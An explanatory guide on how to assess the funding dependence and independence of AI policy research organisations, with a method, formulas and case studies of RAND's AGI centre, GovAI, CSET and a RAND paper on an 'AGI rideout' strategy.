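Public documents rarely show whether a donor changed a conclusion. They can show how much an organisation depends on its donors and what protects its researchers from them. A reader can check this in eight steps:

1. Find out who paid, including anyone who paid through an intermediary.
2. Measure how badly the organisation would suffer if its largest funder left.
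3. Read the grant terms and the conflict-of-interest rules.
4. Look for donors, their employees and people from affected companies on the board.
5. Find out who chose the research question.
6. Check whether anyone outside the organisation reviewed the work.
7. Look for results that the funder would not have wanted.
8. Compare the work with research on the same question by people with other kinds of funder.

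The order matters, because nobody can call a result unwelcome, for example, without knowing whose money paid for it.

### Where to find the money

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US tax return (Form 990) | Revenue, spending, assets and grants to other organisations | The names of a charity's donors |
| UK charity register | Income by category; the attached accounts sometimes name large grants | Most donors' names |
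| EU Transparency Register | Budget, and contributors who give over €10,000 and over 10 percent of it | Smaller donors; organisations that don't register |
| Funders' grant databases | Recipient, amount, date and purpose | Grants that the funder keeps private or hasn't published yet |
| US House witness disclosure forms | Federal and foreign-government money related to the hearing | Private donors |

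Tax returns are most useful for judging an organisation's size. ProPublica's *Concordia Summit Inc*, a page about a nonprofit not involved in this dispute, lists revenue of $7.1 million, expenses of $9.4 million and net assets of minus $3.7 million for 2024. These figures show that the nonprofit had no reserves, but not who its donors were. The British charity register doesn't name donors either. The Charity Commission's *Centre for London* page divides the think tank's £1.2 million income for 2022 into broad categories, such as donations and charitable activities.

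Searching from the donor's side often works better, because a private foundation has to list its grants in its tax return. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles such filings, records $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's AI grants to RAND with published amounts from those two years total $24.5 million. The $14 million it gave for biosecurity could account for most of the difference.

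The same page shows how a correct figure can mislead. Good Ventures' $39.3 million is 79 percent of all the grants to RAND that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024, but the filings it used leave out government contracts. RAND's revenue in fiscal 2024 alone was more than ten times the five-year total for all those grants.

Donor-advised funds, such as the accounts that helped to pay for Horizon, make funding harder to trace, because filings name the charity that manages the account and not the donor who recommended the grant. RAND's list of supporters names both for one gift, from the "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". It names no recommender for another gift from the same trust, or for others through Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, so outsiders can't tell who recommended them.

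Regranting causes a similar problem. If a funder supports an organisation that passes the money on, as happened with Rethink Priorities and IAPS, the funder's database normally names only the first recipient. A reader has to trace the money back another step and avoid counting it twice.

Official figures are also published late, and revenue figures leave out grants whose conditions haven't yet been met. RAND (2026) didn't publish its tax return for the fiscal year to September 2025 until July 2026. At the end of that fiscal year, it had $20.4 million in conditional grants from foundations and other non-government bodies that it had not yet counted as revenue, up from $11.7 million a year earlier. Such grants give an organisation a reason to please its donors before the money appears in its revenue.

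### Measuring dependence

The largest funder's share of income is the simplest measure. A slightly better one takes account of the other funders too. If each funder supplies a share s of the income, the concentration is

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

and 1/C is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal funders that would give the same concentration. Take an invented institute whose three funders supply 70, 20 and 10 percent of its income:

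C = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

1/C ≈ 1.9

The institute has three funders, but its funding is about as concentrated as if it had two equal ones. If the 20 percent funder gets all its own money from the 70 percent funder, the two should count as one. The concentration is then 0.82, and the effective number of funders falls to 1.2.

Reserves determine how long the institute could survive a quarrel. If R is the money it can freely spend, E its yearly spending and I its remaining yearly income after a funder leaves, then it can continue unchanged for

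12 × R / (E − I) months

Suppose the institute spends $10 million a year, receives the same amount and has $6 million in reserves. If it lost its largest funder, its income would fall to $3 million, and the reserves would cover the $7 million yearly gap for about ten months. They would last three years if it lost the 20 percent funder instead. Money that donors have restricted to particular projects should not count as reserves, because the institute may not be able to use it to pay its other staff.

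A reader has to measure all of this for the unit that wrote the report. Suppose the invented institute is one department of a research organisation with an income of $200 million. The institute's largest donor supplies 70 percent of the department's income but only 3.5 percent of the parent's. If the donor left, the parent would have little trouble, but the people who wrote the report could lose their jobs. The parent's reserves would protect those jobs only if its managers were willing to spend them on that department.

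There is no agreed level at which dependence on one funder becomes dangerous. GiveWell's 20 percent cap on support from its main funder is one benchmark, but few organisations in this field could meet it.

### Terms, boards, questions and reviewers

Grant agreements are rarely public. If one is available, the important terms are how long the funding lasts, whether the funder sees drafts, and whether the organisation can publish without permission.

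*Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Lo and Field, 2009), a report for the US Institute of Medicine, describes the concern that financial ties "may unduly influence professional judgments". Such a conflict is a risk, not proof of bad judgement. A useful conflict-of-interest policy says who must disclose what, who reads the disclosures, what happens next and how much of it outsiders can see. These policies usually deal with individuals, though, and an analyst can't remove the conflict by stepping aside when one donor funds the whole organisation.

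A donor's employee on an organisation's governing board is much more worrying than one on its advisory board, because a governing board can usually dismiss the director, while an advisory board can only advise.

A funder can influence which questions researchers study without reading their reports. In its call for AI governance proposals, which Granted AI reposted, Coefficient Giving said it expected many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly from those of most Coefficient Giving staff". But it also said that knowing the perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's odds, and that it was not looking for governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk.

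A named reviewer from another institution is better evidence of outside review than a general statement about quality. Results unwelcome to the funder are stronger evidence of independence if the funder provides much of the unit's budget and the results contradict something the funder cares about.

Two sources are independent of each other only if they share neither people nor donors. GovAI lists affiliates who work at the Tony Blair Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and an adjunct fellow, Lennart Heim, who is also a researcher at RAND. If a GovAI paper and a RAND paper agree about computing power, a reader should check whether Heim worked on both.

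### RAND's AI work

RAND's funding concentration depends on whether you count the US government as one funder or many. If all federal agencies count as one, their 71 percent share alone gives a concentration of about 0.5, equivalent to two equal funders. If the main agencies count separately, the figure is nearer 0.1, equivalent to roughly ten. Counting them separately is better for ordinary research, since the Army has no say over the health department's contracts, but counting them as one is better for a dispute with the White House.

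Neither figure describes the AI centres. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Tallinn and Longview among the people and organisations that made or recommended gifts to its AGI work. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre's current web page, says only that the money comes from operating income and philanthropic supporters, and links to a full list of funders. Neither source gives amounts, and RAND doesn't publish a budget for the centre, so readers can't work out the largest funder's share, how concentrated the funding is or how large the centre's reserves are.

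RAND as a whole could easily survive the loss of its donors. In September 2025, it had $376 million that it could draw on within a year, including investments that its board had set aside. That is nearly four times the year's contributions of $96.7 million. But RAND has not publicly committed to using this money to replace gifts to its AI centres. Donations have also become more important to RAND since around 2020, when they supplied only $9.9 million of its revenue, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*.

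Open Philanthropy let RAND's president decide how to spend its gifts, so the grant terms seem loose. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes staff training, screening of projects for conflicts and mandatory disclosure. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*, which federal regulations require, contains the most detailed rules. RAND's general conflict policy covers other work, but no funder is known to impose a similar requirement on donor-funded AI research.

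The division that contains the AI centres has an advisory board, which RAND lists among the division's philanthropic supporters, so some advisers apparently give money too. Who gave how much, and whether they comment on research, is not public.

The AI centres also differ from the rest of RAND in how they choose questions. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics, but the AGI centre says it initiates its own research. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the work began in December 2023 with the question of how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. It started from the premise that AI equal to or better than humans was a credible possibility. Donors worried about advanced AI would welcome that premise, but many defence analysts would also find it sensible.

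RAND does fairly well on publishing unwelcome results, given its 2024 experiment on biological attacks. RAND as a whole seems difficult for any private donor to pressure, but its AI centres may be much more vulnerable.

### GovAI

Open Philanthropy's database lists ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totalling $13 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million and mentions a further grant in May 2025. The amount of the May grant is missing, so the total is at least $15.8 million. About 81 percent of the $15.8 million was general support, which gives GovAI a lot of freedom to choose its questions.

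GovAI says that most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, but a reader can't calculate the current share without GovAI's total income for each year. The best available figures are rounded totals from the EA Forum, which only run to July 2022. Of the money from three funders, Open Philanthropy had supplied 80 percent, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 16 percent and Effective Altruism Funds 5 percent. That gives a concentration of 0.66, or 1.5 effective funders. The funding was probably a little less concentrated than this, since GovAI also names the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the Waking Up Foundation as funders, without giving amounts.

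The figure for GovAI's reserves is also missing, and it has become harder to work out. GovAI's *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, describes an American parent organisation with a British subsidiary. A reader would need the accounts of both and would have to subtract any money that one sent to the other.

GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision, and those with a strong one must not offer an opinion on it either. GovAI also doesn't accept donations from companies. But the page with these rules is evidently out of date, since it still describes Effective Ventures as GovAI's temporary sponsor and Allan Dafoe as chair of its advisory board. In 2021 that board included a researcher from Open Philanthropy, and GovAI planned to turn it into a board of trustees. The most useful thing GovAI could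 add to the page is whether an employee of a major funder is now a trustee.

Journals and conferences have peer-reviewed some of GovAI's papers. The recommendations in its best-known policy paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, fit its main funder's concerns, so the paper does not show whether GovAI would publish an unwelcome result. GovAI seems free to choose its subjects but very dependent on one donor, and there is little public evidence about what it would do if its findings displeased that donor.

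### CSET

CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top group, at $10 million or more, and its three known grants total $105 million. Six donors gave between $1 million and $10 million, including the Hewlett Foundation, the Musk Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

These bands allow a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of the funding. Hewlett's grants come to about $3.3 million. If the remaining donors gave the minimum in their bands, they and Hewlett gave about $10 million in total, and Open Philanthropy's share would be 91 percent, with 1.2 effective funders. If all the donors other than Open Philanthropy gave the maximum in their bands, they gave about $66 million, and Open Philanthropy's share would be 61 percent, with 2.5 effective funders. The calculation assumes that the bands cover every year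 since 2019 and that each "Anonymous" entry is one donor, but CSET states neither.

This report has no figures for CSET's reserves or current income. The reserves are difficult to find because CSET is part of Georgetown University and doesn't file a separate tax return.

When CSET announced the grant in 2021, its director, Dewey Murdick, said the funding let researchers choose important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". CSET says its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas.

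CSET employees have to disclose outside interests to their managers. CSET records these in a register, which it reviews twice a year and whenever a project begins. It can add a disclosure to a report or take someone off the project. The register is internal, so outsiders see only the disclosures that CSET chooses to publish.

Unlike GovAI, CSET accepts money from AI companies. Apple, Microsoft, Scale AI and Nvidia are among its smaller donors. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, which is probably too little to affect CSET's work on chip exports, but a report that mentions Nvidia should still disclose the donation. Google.org gave at least $1 million, which deserves more attention.

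Most of CSET's money comes from one source, but the grant terms were good for its independence while the grants lasted. There is less public information on outside review and on findings that its main funder disliked.

### The "AGI Rideout" paper

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) uses nuclear history to argue for riding out the AI race instead of trying to win it at any cost. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons. By the late 1960s both had arsenals that could survive such an attack, so their leaders had less reason to act in a hurry. Frelinger and Mueller want similar resilience for AI, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

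RAND's web page for the paper lists no funder. But another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, thanks Frelinger and Mueller among colleagues at the AGI centre, so the centre's funding arrangements probably apply to the paper. In that case philanthropists may well have paid for part of it, though the share is not stated.

RAND says that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The commitment is clear, but outsiders can't verify it, and it doesn't cover the choice of subject. Frelinger's background could explain this paper's subject without any donor influence, since he says in the RAND podcast about the paper that he began at RAND as a nuclear analyst.

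The Rideout paper does worst on outside review. It belongs to RAND's "expert insights" series, which offers perspectives on current policy. RAND says that all its research reports, such as *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), go through "rigorous peer review", and the *Prisoner's Dilemma* study thanks its two reviewers. The page for the Rideout paper has no such statement and names no reviewer. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* describes checks at several stages of a project, so somebody may have reviewed the paper, but a reader shouldn't assume that an outsider did.

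The paper's conclusions would disappoint several possible funders. Frelinger and Mueller reject restricting the pace of AI, which some groups that share donors with RAND have campaigned for. They also reject putting victory in the AI race above all else, which is close to the position of the administration whose agencies supply most of RAND's income. But they agree with the donors that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, so the paper is only moderate evidence of independence from those donors.

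*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), in the same series, takes a view much closer to effective altruism. It argues that leaders have a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever their nationality, and that the risk of catastrophe should rule out some strategies. RAND evidently doesn't require its researchers to agree on how to justify AI strategy.

There are few good comparisons for Frelinger and Mueller's work. FAS (2026), a report on AGI and global risk from the Federation of American Scientists, comes from a separate institution, but the Future of Life Institute paid for it, so its agreement with their work would be weaker evidence than it seems. In policy exercises run by Predd and colleagues, participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Frelinger and Mueller's worry that such beliefs are dangerous, but the finding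 comes from their own colleagues.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is a better challenge because it attacks the premise, arguing that the promise of imminent AGI is distorting debates about AI's effects on society. Mueller's partial answer is that most of his argument applies to any much more advanced AI, whether or not it counts as AGI. A reader would need to check AI Now's funders before treating it as independent. The ideal comparison would be a study, funded only by a defence ministry, of the same strategy.

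### Two errors

Dismissing an argument because of its funder is a mistake. Frelinger and Mueller's nuclear analogy depends on whether a country can make its AI systems as hard to destroy as submarines carrying missiles. That is a question about AI and military technology, and Tallinn's donations don't affect the answer. Funding matters more for what a reader can't check, such as which evidence the researchers left out or how they made a close judgement.

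Even then, a conclusion that suits the funder can be evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. A researcher with no stake in it would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. An endorsement should then raise the reader's estimate to 80 percent. A researcher whose funder likes the claim might endorse it 90 percent of the time if true and 60 percent if false. Their endorsement should raise the estimate to 60 percent:

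0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

That is weaker evidence, but it would be worthless only if the researcher was equally likely to endorse the claim whether it was true or false. (The percentages are invented.)

It is also a mistake to accept a report because its host is prestigious. RAND has published both a peer-reviewed experiment and an essay whose web page mentions no reviewer. Georgetown's name on a CSET report doesn't mean that the university's professors have checked it. A famous institution has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to expect fewer careless mistakes, but a much weaker reason to think that the unit that produced the report could afford to lose its largest donor.
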